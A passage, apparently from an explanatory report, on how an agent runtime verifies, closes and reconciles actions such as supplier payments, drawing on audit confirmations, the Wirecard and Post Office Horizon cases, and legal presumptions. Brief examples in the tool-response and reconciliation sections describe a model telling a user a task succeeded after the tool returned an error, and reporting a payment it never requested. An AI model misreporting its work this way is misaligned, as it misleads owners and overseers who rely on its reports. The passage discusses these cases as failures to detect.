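Some auditors have used negative confirmations, which ask the third party to reply only if it disagrees. The PCAOB considers these much weaker evidence and doesn't accept them as sufficient on their own. The UK edition of ISA 505, issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), prohibits them. An agent that treats an invoice as paid because the supplier hasn't complained is also relying on silence, but without having asked the supplier to reply if it disagrees.

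Some third parties will answer auditors only through one particular intermediary, according to The Trusted Professional, a newspaper for accountants in New York State. A document from the SEC, the US securities regulator, lists the growth of such services as one reason for revising the standard, along with cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of the process. AS 2310 requires the auditor to find out how the intermediary prevents interception and alteration, and whether those controls work. The auditor must also check whether the company could override the controls, through ownership of the intermediary or a contract that gives it influence, for instance. If it could, the auditor may not use the intermediary.

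Small businesses often get their bank data through a similar intermediary, a service that collects transactions from several banks. If the payment provider owns that service, the "bank statement" fails the override test, and the bookkeeper should log in to the bank herself. The PCAOB gives much the same example for auditors, who can view the account directly on the bank's secure website when no reliable confirmation is available.

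Finally, when deciding whether to ask the third party at all, the auditor must consider what it stands to gain and any information about its motivation or bias towards the company. At Wirecard, this mattered more than how the letters were delivered.

### The Wirecard confirmations

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that a trustee held large sums for it in escrow accounts in Asia. By June 2020 the claimed total had reached €1.9 billion. The money did not exist, and Wirecard collapsed. Ernst & Young (EY) had audited its accounts for almost a decade.

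The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small firm in Singapore. Alkhatib (2025), in *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*, reports that on 23 February 2016 EY asked Citadelle to confirm all the balances it held for the Wirecard group at the end of 2015. EY wrote directly to the third party, and its request worked much like a blank form because it asked for each company's balance.

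The first answer EY received from Citadelle, the trustee, was true. In late March, according to The Irish Times (2023), Citadelle's director told EY in writing that his firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. Wirecard's accounts listed about €150 million there. On 29 March EY asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", as opposed to "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow.

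It followed the same day. Alkhatib writes that Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, had sent the director draft wording. The director copied it into three letters on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed them to EY. The letters described three accounts with balances ranging from €30 million to more than €66 million.

These letters would pass most of the checks in the previous sections. They came from the stated sender, answered EY's question, and reached EY without passing through Wirecard. But the figures came from Wirecard, so EY was comparing Wirecard's accounts with a copy of the same accounts. EY had held an independent answer, but lost it when it took the discrepancy back to Wirecard, whose claim it was testing. In the calculation above, this means c went from near zero to one within a few days.

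Later confirmations were also unreliable. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive and the chief witness in a trial in Munich, testified that he had created false bank statements and balance confirmations himself, and that Citadelle had then sent them to EY.

The director issued 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion between March 2016 and April 2018, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The court found that he did so to maintain a business relationship with Marsalek, Bellenhaus and James O'Sullivan, a British businessman who had instigated five of the letters. In January 2026 it sentenced the director to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal. Wirecard's former chief executive denies the charges against him in Munich, where the trial was still under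 way in September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

The accounts were supposedly at OCBC, a large Singapore bank. Kahn (2020) reports in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and said it was legally required to rely on the trustee. It has also described the fraud as elaborate and hard for any audit to uncover. OCBC might well have left a letter from EY unanswered. But under AS 2310's present rules, an auditor who gets no reply has to look for other evidence, and the lack of a reply doesn't make the trustee's confirmation more reliable.

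Wirecard then said that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY tried a different kind of test, asking Wirecard to transfer €440 million in four tranches to prove that the accounts existed, according to The National. Nobody can make a payment from an account that doesn't exist, even with a forged letter stating its balance.

EY also approached the two banks, asking the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) to investigate documents that showed more than €800 million there (Inquirer Business, *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*, 2020). Philstar (2020) reports that in June 2020 BPI and BDO told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account. This direct answer was enough to settle the question after four years of letters. Both banks also said publicly that Wirecard was not a customer.

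Asking the bank is an incomplete remedy, because a letter could come from a real employee of a real bank and still be false. The head of the Philippine anti-money-laundering agency told Wright, in *Wirecard*, that the banks had reported dismissing the junior officers involved in issuing the false documents. Brian Fox, a former accountant who founded a network for electronic confirmations, told Kahn that such employees are rarely authorised to confirm balances, so frauds work by steering the auditor to the wrong person. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, had its auditors send a request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers. An agent should therefore take the supplier's contact details from the contract or an old invoice, never from the provider's message.

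### When only the provider can see the outcome

An agent can check a bank balance with the bank, but many actions, such as deleting a backup, leave nothing an outsider can look up. If agents needed two independent sources to confirm every action, they could never confirm many of them.

Figuera regards the provider's position as an advantage. Sello relies on the called service because it receives the call directly and, unlike the agent's operator, has no obvious reason to misrepresent it. This is a convincing reason to trust a receipt showing that the agent requested a payment of $4,800. But when the provider confirms that it made the payment, it is reporting on its own work, so the same receipt is not independent evidence of that. Zhu and Cai call an outcome verifiable if it can be checked against evidence outside the model's own narrative. A provider's confirmation can meet that standard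 without being a check on the provider.

When the provider is the only source of confirmation, its incentives matter more. A payment company may gain from a false "succeeded" by earning a fee, keeping its published success rate high, or holding the money for a few more days. But the unpaid supplier will complain within weeks, and the company risks losing customers and possibly its licence. A provider has a stronger incentive to lie about deleting data, because real deletion takes work, the data may be valuable, and customers can hardly ever find out. A provider's confirmation therefore deserves more trust when others would soon discover a lie, even if its software is no better.

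Employees and contractors have interests of their own, as Citadelle's director did. When the first request arrived, his firm stood to lose a client, though it was not hiding a failure of its own. An agent can't investigate these interests, but the owner can decide in advance which kinds of action a given provider may confirm alone.

Some independence is usually available even so.

| Further evidence | What it can catch | What it will miss |
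|---|---|---|
| A record from another system at the provider, such as its settlement file | An error in the database that produced the response | A lie, or a fault in both systems |
| The status page on a device outside the runtime | A fault or malware in the runtime | Any error on the provider's side |
| Using the result, for example trying a password that the provider says it has cancelled | A change that never took effect | Whether the change lasts or applies everywhere |
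| The person at the other end, such as the supplier or a hotel | An error or a lie by the provider | That person's own mistakes and interests |
| Earlier confirmations that the owner later checked | A provider that is often wrong | A new fault, or a lie reserved for a large payment |

The settlement file is probably close to the source in the illustration that copies half the time. Such a source would cut the chance of error from 1.05% to 0.64%, which is worth having if the file is free to download. Using the result of the action is often a much better check, because it doesn't depend on the provider's description of what it did. EY's request for a transfer was the same kind of check on a larger scale.

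The supplier's interest is opposed to the provider's. By confirming that she received the $4,800, she gives up her claim to it, so she has little reason to confirm unless it is true. She loses nothing by denying that she received it, and could even get paid twice. The workshop can therefore rely more on her confirmation than on her denial.

The provider's track record is easy to overlook because it contains no information about the present payment. If the workshop has compared 300 past "succeeded" messages with its bank statements and found a debit behind every one, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such messages are false. A provider with a 1% error rate would send 300 messages without an error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The comparisons count only if they were with the bank's records. A track record would not have helped EY, because its earlier confirmations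 were false too and it had compared them only with each other.

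## Deciding when a confirmation closes an action

A second source or a good track record makes it less likely that a payment reported as done never happened, but can't rule it out. At some point the workshop has to close the action, which means treating it as done and making no more checks or retries. When to do that depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### The closing rule

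The runtime should make a further check when

(chance that the action did not happen) × (share of such errors the check catches) × (loss from closing wrongly) > (cost of the check)

In the previous section's example, 1.05% of the payments the provider reported as done had not happened. Suppose checking the bank statement costs $0.50 and catches 90% of these errors. On average, the check then saves 0.0105 × 0.9, or 0.945%, of the loss from an undetected error, so it saves more than it costs when that loss is above about $53.

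If the supplier charges a $240 late fee, the check saves $2.27 on average and costs 50 cents, so it is worth making. Over 1,000 such invoices, the checks would cost $500 and prevent nine or ten late fees. If a mistake would cost only $20, the check saves 19 cents on average, which is less than it costs, and the runtime should close the action without it.

The loss in this calculation is only the late fee and perhaps some time waiting for timber, because if the payment never left, the workshop still has the $4,800 it owes. If the money went to the wrong account, the workshop could lose the full $4,800, and the bank statement would not reveal the error. If asking the supplier also costs $0.50 and catches 90% of such errors, it is worth doing when more than about one payment in 8,600 goes to the wrong account. The entry for invoice 2207 therefore requires the supplier's confirmation as well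 as the debit.

The share of errors caught depends on when the runtime checks and which system it checks. A check on 31 October may find the payment missing too late to avoid the fee. A check that tests only part of the postcondition also catches fewer errors. If the check uses another of the provider's own systems and catches only 40% of the errors, the break-even loss rises from $53 to about $119.

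The workshop will have only rough estimates for most of these numbers, but these are often enough. With a $240 fee, the $0.50 check would remain worthwhile unless the chance of error fell from 1.05% to below 0.23%.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check is useful only if someone would act differently because of its result. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this principle in a method for deciding when an agent should recheck a memory. Their example is a delivery address stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

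They also show that when the stakes are very high, an agent may do best to skip an imperfect check and decline to act. For the workshop, the equivalent of declining is to leave the payment open and ask the bookkeeper. Suppose that she needs $10 worth of time to phone the supplier, and that the call settles the matter. Suppose also that the bank check raises a false alarm for 1% of completed payments, and that every alarm leads to a call. The expected costs are:

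| Loss from closing wrongly | Close at once | Check the bank first | Ask the bookkeeper at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.21 | $0.71 | $10.00 |
| $240 | $2.52 | $0.95 | $10.00 |
| $10,000 | $105.00 | $11.19 | $10.00 |

The calls add about 19 cents to the cost of each check, which raises the break-even loss from $53 to about $73. For potential losses above about $8,900, asking at once is cheapest. When $10,000 is at stake, a clean bank check would still leave an expected loss of $10.71, so the bookkeeper should phone the supplier regardless of the check's result.

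Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments. When they changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and evidence the same, the agent checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It took harmful actions in none of the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the loss did so in 64.2% of them.

In the paper's main test, an agent that made every available check took a harmful action in 23.7% of cases, partly because some checks gave wrong answers. The paper's method took no harmful actions and spent 38% less on checks, though it acted in fewer cases (44% against 63%). In a second environment, the method took a harmful action in 7.9% of cases, slightly more than when the agent made every check. These experiments tested checks made before an action, so they support the closing rule only by analogy.

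### Closing wrongly and repeating wrongly

After a timeout, the agent can make two opposite mistakes. It can close a payment that never happened, or repeat one that did.

Wang (2026) tested three model families in *Callability Is Not Operability* and found that interfaces designed to make writes safe, for example through idempotency keys, reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Adding verification reduced false claims about the final state by 27.8 points, but this benefit varied greatly between models.

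For invoice 2207, closing wrongly costs the $240 late fee, while repeating wrongly sends out another $4,800. A regular supplier would return the money, so the mistake might cost $60 of the bookkeeper's time. A stranger might keep it all. Let q be the chance that the first payment did not happen, and D the cost of a duplicate. If the agent has no working key and can't check, repeating the payment is better than leaving it when

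q × $240 > (1 − q) × D

Repeating a payment is justified only if q is above 20% for the regular supplier, or above 95% for the stranger. After a "succeeded" response, q is only about 1%, so the agent shouldn't pay either of them again. After a timeout, q was about one half in the earlier example of a lossy network, which would justify repeating the payment to the supplier but not to the stranger.

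Evidence too weak to close an action can therefore also be too weak to justify repeating it. For some actions, though, repeating does less harm than leaving the action undone. A second appointment reminder mildly annoys a customer, who might miss the appointment without any reminder.

### When someone chooses which confirmations to falsify

The 1.05% is an average over all payments. It's a reasonable estimate for a single payment if errors occur at random, but a forger or a dishonest provider can choose which payments to lie about.

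In the previous section's illustration, 100 of 9,505 "done" reports were false, a rate of 1.05%. If an attacker placed all of them among the 200 largest payments, half of the reports about those payments would be false, but the workshop would still be using the 1.05% rate for them.

A dishonest provider can also exploit the threshold. If it knows that the workshop never checks when less than $53 is at stake, it can report $50 payments as done and keep the money. The expected loss under the rule is about 53 cents per payment, but the provider could take the full $50 each time until someone complained.

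The workshop can guard against this by always checking payments above a fixed amount, however good the provider's record is, and checking a random sample of the rest. Suppose the runtime checks 5% of small payments, and each check has a 90% chance of catching a false report. A provider that makes 50 false reports then has about a 10% chance of going undetected, and one that makes 100 has about a 1% chance. The sampling costs an average of 2.5 cents per payment.

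The provider must not be able to predict which payments the runtime will check, so the runtime should read the bank's records without telling the provider. An attacker may also be able to defeat the check, for example by tampering with the bank data on its way to the runtime, in which case the 90% figure would be far too high.

Published error rates help little here because researchers chose the faults themselves in the experiments described so far. Althoubi states this limit for his file-editing guard, which he designed for an agent that makes mistakes rather than one that tries to evade the check.

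### What each type of action needs

The table below proposes the minimum required to close each type of action. It is based on the evidence in the preceding sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Type of action | Stage | Authentication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and cheap, such as a calendar entry | Executed | A response over TLS that matches the request | None for most actions, with a random sample checked elsewhere |
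| Reversible and costly, such as paying a regular supplier | Visible in the target system | An authenticated message bound to this request by a payment number or key | At least one source outside the provider, such as the bank or the supplier |
| Irreversible, such as paying a stranger or emailing every customer | Visible, and settled if money moves | As above, with a public-key signature if the provider offers one | Before sending, the owner's approval and a check of the recipient against a separate record; afterwards, a source outside the provider |
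| Unobservable, such as deleting a provider's backups | The latest stage that the provider will state explicitly | A signed statement that the owner can show to others | None available, so the entry reads "provider states", not "done" |

The same $4,800 payment can belong in either of two rows, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse but a regular supplier can return a duplicate payment.

For irreversible actions, most of the checking has to come before the action. A later check can stop the agent from repeating a mistake or let the owner warn people, but it can't recall a sent email. Althoubi argues for refusing any action that the runtime can't verify beforehand. This blocks some valid actions, but the agent can retry those, whereas it can't undo harmful ones.

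Reading back a calendar entry usually takes almost no effort, so the runtime should often do it even though the table doesn't require it. In the calendar tests described earlier, most agents that read entries back corrected their mistakes.

### Closing provisionally

The agent has other work to do between the provider's answer at 10:02 on 28 October and the debit at the bank. It can close the payment provisionally, which means it carries on as if the payment will go through while the runtime keeps the entry open and continues to check.

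The agent may take steps that are easy to undo. It can file the invoice under "payment sent" and subtract $4,800 from the money available for other bills. It should not pay the invoice again, delete the payment records, or do anything costly that depends on the supplier having the money. If the agent is going to order a truck to collect the timber, the cost of a wasted trip becomes part of the loss in the closing rule, so a check that wasn't worth making before may become worthwhile.

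The agent's message to the bookkeeper should state what the provider reported, what is still unconfirmed and when the agent will check again. For example, the agent could write, "The provider accepted the $4,800 payment for invoice 2207 at 10:02 today. The bank has not shown the debit yet. I will update you by noon tomorrow." The bookkeeper can then decide whether to tell the supplier that the money is on its way. If the agent wrote only "I have paid the invoice," she would have no reason to ask whether the bank had shown the debit.

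Several events should end the provisional status and send the payment back for investigation:

- the deadline of noon on 29 October passes without the expected evidence;
- the bank shows a wrong amount, a second debit or a returned payment;
- the supplier reports that the money has not arrived;
- the provider corrects its status, or announces a fault or a stolen signing key that affects this payment.

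None of these events justifies paying again. The runtime should set the status to "unknown" unless the evidence establishes what went wrong. A provisional closing that turns out to be wrong does much less harm than a wrong final one, because the deadline falls a day before the invoice is due and the bookkeeper still has time to avoid the late fee.

An action may need to be reopened even after a final closing, since a bank can return a payment weeks later. The runtime should keep the entry and its evidence, and reopen the entry when this kind of event occurs. Reconciliation covers how to settle a disagreement after closing.

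### Is the tool's response the record, or only a claim?

People who build agents disagree about how much to trust a tool's response. tianpan.co's *Silent Success* argues that the response is the authoritative sign of success and that the model's prose should carry no weight. In its example, a tool returns an error and the model then tells the user that the update is on its way. The article recommends recording the model's claim and the tool's response separately, raising an alert when they differ, and not counting a turn as complete if the model has ignored an error.

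*Reliable Agents Verify Every Tool Call* takes the opposite view, that tool responses are only claims. A command can return a success code even when it did the wrong thing. The article advises testing a postcondition after every action with side effects, saving the state before continuing, and asking a person if the result is still ambiguous.

Both articles are opinion pieces without measurements, and they mostly address different conflicts. *Silent Success* is right when the model and the tool disagree, so the runtime should go by the provider if it answers "rejected" and the model writes "paid". If the provider answers "succeeded" but the supplier's account shows nothing, *Reliable Agents* is right, because the response is weaker evidence than the state of the target system.

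*When Tools Lie*, a later article on tianpan.co, the same site as *Silent Success*, moves towards the second view. It describes services that report success when a request has only entered a queue, and queues whose worker program has stopped running. It recommends that the runtime withhold "success" from the model until ordinary code has observed the postcondition.

Observing a postcondition sometimes still means trusting the tool. *Reliable Agents* suggests one postcondition for sending a message: the system returns a message identifier. But that identifier is part of the tool's response.

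The provider's answer can be enough to close an action when its database is the system of record, the one the parties have agreed to treat as authoritative. If the agent books a hotel room directly with the hotel, the hotel's reservation system determines whether a booking exists. Even then, the runtime should look up the reservation, because the first response may have come before the system saved it. The supplier and the workshop have not agreed to treat the payment provider's database as authoritative, so its "succeeded" response for invoice 2207 does not by itself establish that the invoice was paid.

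### What the law presumes from a confirmation

Under some laws, a confirmation creates a presumption, so a court treats a fact as established unless someone disproves it. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996 for countries to enact, with changes if they wish. Article 14 covers acknowledgements of receipt that the sender requested or the parties agreed on (UNCITRAL, 1999).

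If the workshop gets such an acknowledgement from the provider, the law presumes that the provider received the workshop's message. Unless the parties have agreed on a particular form, an automated reply is enough, and so is conduct that shows receipt, such as shipping the goods ordered. But under the article, the law does not presume that the content received matches the content sent, so the provider might have received an order for $480 when the workshop sent one for $4,800. If the acknowledgement states that the message met agreed technical requirements, the law also presumes that it did.

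The article leaves all other legal consequences to other laws. UNCITRAL's guide gives the example of a business that sends an offer and gets an acknowledgement, which shows that the offer arrived but not that the other side accepted it.

Article 14 also covers a missing acknowledgement. If the sender made the message conditional on an acknowledgement, the law treats the message as never sent until one arrives. Otherwise, after waiting a reasonable time, the sender may notify the recipient and set a further deadline. If that passes too, the sender may give notice that it is treating the message as never sent. This resembles provisional closing, but it changes only the parties' legal positions, so a delayed payment order could still go through afterwards.

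Retries fall under Article 13, which lets a recipient treat each message as separate unless it knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that the message was a duplicate. A provider that received two identical $4,800 orders might be entitled to carry out both, unless they shared an idempotency key, which would show that the second was a repeat. According to a secretariat note from UNCITRAL (2026), few countries have enacted this part of Article 13. The note also suggests that a planned consolidated text may have less need for the rules on acknowledgements, because business practice has changed.

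The European Union's eIDAS regulation provides a stronger presumption for messages sent through a qualified electronic registered delivery service, the electronic counterpart of registered post. The two presumptions compare as follows:

| Fact | Acknowledgement under Article 14 | Qualified delivery under eIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrived | Presumed | Presumed |
| Its content did not change | Not presumed | Presumed |
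| The identified sender sent it and the identified addressee received it | Only receipt by the addressee | Presumed |
| The stated times of sending and receipt are accurate | Not presumed | Presumed |
| The recipient did what the message asked | Not presumed | Not presumed |

To qualify for this treatment, a service must identify both parties, protect the message with an advanced electronic signature or seal, and add a qualified time stamp. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* (2025) sets detailed standards that a service can follow to show compliance. They include archiving evidence of each delivery, keeping the signing key in a certified device, and testing the network's defences against intruders at least once a year. A service without qualified status gets no such presumption, but a court can't reject its evidence merely because it is electronic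 or because the service lacks that status.

The provider would find it hard to deny receiving the workshop's order for $4,800 at 10:02 if the order came through a qualified service, or to deny replying "succeeded" if it sent the reply the same way. Neither presumption would establish that the supplier had received the money.

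## Reconciling records that disagree

By the end of October, invoice 2207 may appear in four records: the runtime's entry, the provider's list of payments, the workshop's bank statement and the supplier's books. To reconcile them, someone compares them item by item and resolves whatever doesn't match. Unlike the closing rule, reconciliation covers every payment in a period, including those the runtime has already closed, so it can find mistakes that nobody had a reason to look for.

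### The procedure

For two records, the steps are:

1. Fix a period, a cut-off time and a time zone, and download both lists in full.
2. Match the items by operation identifier, such as pay-2207-1.
3. Compare the fields of each matched pair: amount, currency, recipient's account, reference, time and status.
4. Sort the differences by cause: timing, missing, duplicate or altered.
5. Give each difference a deadline and a person who has to resolve it.
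6. Resolve it with evidence, preferably from outside both records.
7. Correct the wrong record by adding a new entry, and leave the old one in place.

Converting both records to the same time zone before comparing them prevents many false differences. If the provider keeps its list in Coordinated Universal Time, a payment sent from New York at 9 p.m. on 31 October appears under 1 November.

Bank statements often lack the operation identifier. The runtime then has to match on the provider's payment number or, if that is missing too, on amount, recipient and date. A provider may also collect several payments in one debit. A line for $6,350 could combine payments of $4,800, $1,200 and $350, but other combinations might add up to the same total, so the runtime needs the provider's breakdown.

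A matching identifier doesn't guarantee that the other fields match. Hu and colleagues tested receipts that tie each claim to its evidence, removing one check at a time. The remaining checks caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the substitutions that the missing check targeted. Similarly, a reconciliation that compares amounts but not account numbers will miss most payments to the wrong account.

For invoice 2207, the four causes might look like this:

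| Cause | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The provider lists the payment on 28 October, and the bank has not yet debited it | Noon on 29 October, as in the runtime's entry |
| Missing | The runtime recorded a payment that the provider has no trace of | The same day, because the supplier may be unpaid |
| Duplicate | The bank shows two debits of $4,800 | The same day, while the money is easier to recover |
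| Altered | The supplier received $4,785 | 30 October, when the full amount is due |

A timing difference should disappear by itself, so if the debit hasn't appeared by the deadline, the item belongs under "missing", even though it's tempting to keep the "timing" label because it requires no work.

The last step matters most when only one field is wrong. Suppose a bank along the way deducted a $15 fee, and the supplier wants the full amount. The workshop's record would then read:

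| Date | Entry | Credited to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | pay-2207-1: payment sent | $4,800 |
| 30 October | Correction to pay-2207-1: bank fee, see the supplier's statement | −$15 |
| 30 October | pay-2207-2: remainder of invoice 2207 | $15 |

If the bookkeeper had overwritten $4,800 with $4,785, her record would no longer match the $4,800 debit at the workshop's bank, and the next reconciliation would turn up a difference she had created. Nobody could tell from the record what it had contained before, or why she changed it.

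### A batch of 1,000 payments

A bookkeeper can reconcile one invoice by hand, but a larger company's agent might send 1,000 payments through the same provider in October. The agent's record might list 980 as done, 8 as failed and 12 as unknown, while the provider's lists 985 as done and 10 as failed, with no entry for the other 5.

Someone who compares only the totals for "done" will find a difference of 5. Matching the payments by identifier gives a fuller picture:

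| Agent's record | Provider: done | Provider: failed | Provider: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 978 | 0 | 2 | 980 |
| Failed | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Unknown | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 985 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |

The two records agree on 978 completed payments and 7 failures. The other 15 payments need resolving, although the totals for completed payments differ by only 5. The provider counts 7 payments as completed that the agent does not, and the agent counts 2 that the provider has no record of, so these errors partly cancel in the totals. If the provider had no record of 7 payments that the agent counted as completed, instead of 2, the totals would be equal, but 20 payments would need resolving.

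The 15 payments fall into five groups:

| Agent | Provider | Payments | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Absent | 2 | A forged or misread confirmation, or a gap in the provider's list | Find the request and the response in the runtime's log, then ask the provider |
| Failed | Done | 1 | The provider returned an error after making the payment | Look for a second payment of the same invoice |
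| Unknown | Done | 6 | The response got lost | Find the debit at the bank, then close |
| Unknown | Failed | 3 | The notice of rejection got lost | Check that the rejection is final, then pay again |
| Unknown | Absent | 3 | The request never arrived, or is still on its way | Wait until it can no longer take effect, then retry with the original key |

The company should start with the payment that the agent recorded as failed, because someone may already have paid that invoice again another way. A duplicate payment becomes harder to recover once the recipient has spent the money.

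The two payments that the provider has no record of come next. Figuera considers a mismatch between an agent's report and the receipts from the services it called a strong warning sign in itself. Here it could mean that the model reported a payment it never requested, or that the runtime accepted a message from someone else. The company's books show these invoices as paid, so nobody is following up on them.

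The 12 unknown payments are the largest group but the least dangerous, because the runtime already treats them as unresolved. The seven payments that both records show as failed need no reconciling, but the company still has to pay those invoices.

### When the bank statement disagrees with both

The company then compares the 978 payments on which the two records agree with its bank statement and finds debits for only 976. The agent and the provider both list the other two as done, but the money does not seem to have left the account. Their agreement was weak evidence because the runtime marked a payment as done whenever the provider answered "succeeded", so the agent's record only copied the provider's.

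The two missing debits may only be delayed. A payment sent on Friday 30 October might not reach the bank statement until Monday 2 November, so the company could set Monday as the deadline. If no debit has appeared by then, it should ask the provider whether the orders are still queued before paying those suppliers again.

Checking a sample is a poor way to find errors this rare. If the company compared 50 of the 978 payments with the statement, it would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two errors. For a 95% chance, it would have to check about 760. A program can compare all 978 almost as easily as a sample, so sampling makes sense mainly when a person has to do the checking.

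The company should also check the reverse, that every debit matches a recorded payment. If the agent had paid a stranger through a second provider, neither list would contain the payment, but the bank statement would show an unexplained debit.

### Which record should prevail

Always accepting the same party's record would be the simplest rule, but it would cause errors whichever party the company chose. If it accepted the provider's record, it would finish the reconciliation in minutes, but the two payments with no debit would stay marked as done. If it accepted the agent's, it would send the "failed" payment again, although the provider had already made it.

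It's better to decide which record to prefer for each disputed fact:

| Disputed fact | Record to start from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent requested | The runtime's log | The runtime saved the request before anyone knew the outcome |
| What the provider did with the order | The provider's record | Nobody else can see the provider's internal steps |
| Whether the money left | The workshop's bank statement | The bank keeps that account |
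| Whether the money arrived | The supplier's bank statement | The credit appears there |
| What the workshop owed | The approved invoice | It existed before the agent did anything |

These are starting points, and better evidence should override them. For example, the provider's record is the best source on what the provider processed, but a missing debit is a good reason to doubt it.

Companies can also agree in advance on a system of record. A contract might make the provider's ledger conclusive unless it contains an obvious error. This helps because both sides know which figures to use during a dispute, and one of them is responsible for keeping the ledger correct. The agreement may also determine who bears the loss if the ledger is wrong.

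But the contract can't make the ledger accurate. If the provider's ledger lists invoice 2207 as paid and the supplier has received nothing, the contract may settle what the workshop and the provider owe each other, but the supplier is still owed $4,800. Such an agreement is reasonable only if the other party can inspect the data behind an entry and has a practical way to get errors corrected. Sub-postmasters in the United Kingdom had very little access to that data and very little ability to get errors corrected.

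### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post office branches. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

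When Horizon's figure disagreed with the sub-postmaster's own account, the Post Office preferred Horizon's. More than 500 claimants, led by Alan Bates, later sued the Post Office in the High Court, which issued two important judgments in 2019.

The March judgment found that Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. A sub-postmaster could call a helpline, but he had to accept the figure on the screen to begin the next trading period, so the system could not record the difference as unresolved.

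The December judgment found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. If someone changes a ledger this way, the person responsible for the balance can't tell those changes from her own transactions. A labelled correction entry would have let her see what had happened.

According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew about errors that an operator could not see but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office also spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act to quash the remaining convictions.

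### The English presumption about computers

The law made it harder for sub-postmasters to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explained in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

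The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that after section 69 was repealed, courts instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had argued for the change. Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who considers it a colossal mistake because it assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. A false "succeeded" for invoice 2207 would be an exception to both assumptions, because the bookkeeper would see an ordinary confirmation and nothing she typed would have caused the error.

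A defendant can rebut the presumption in principle, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an opinion article, objects that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu had that access.

One argument for keeping the presumption is that courts use computer records constantly, and having to prove that every device worked could delay many cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that a different presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. It accepts, however, that a change might help defendants question the evidence against them. That help would matter most when the other side has kept quiet about a fault.

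Some other countries are stricter about digital evidence. In March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, described a letter from the minister on this subject to the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning.

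In the same debate, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment that would have removed the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes those rules, and its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes a modest aim of encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting such evidence, and places the proposal in Part 20 of the rules.

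The next set of amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, leaves Part 20 unchanged, so the presumption still appears to be in force. Most of those amendments took effect on 5 October 2026. The presumption also applies in civil cases, and Lord Arbuthnot had asked whether the government would deal with those too.

An English court would probably start by presuming that the provider's system had worked if the workshop and its provider were in dispute. But it would have just as much reason to presume that the workshop's runtime had worked, so the presumption can't settle the dispute. The sub-postmasters had no comparable system of their own. The workshop would be in a stronger position if it had kept both the entry that the runtime saved before sending the payment and a statement obtained directly from its bank.

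### Synapse and the missing deposits

Horizon was a single official ledger that contained errors. At Synapse Financial Technologies, an American company that collapsed in 2024, no single ledger could show where customers' money was.

Synapse connected financial apps to banks. Money that customers deposited through an app went into pooled accounts at partner banks such as Evolve Bank & Trust. A bank could see the total in a pooled account, but it relied on Synapse's ledger to know each customer's share.

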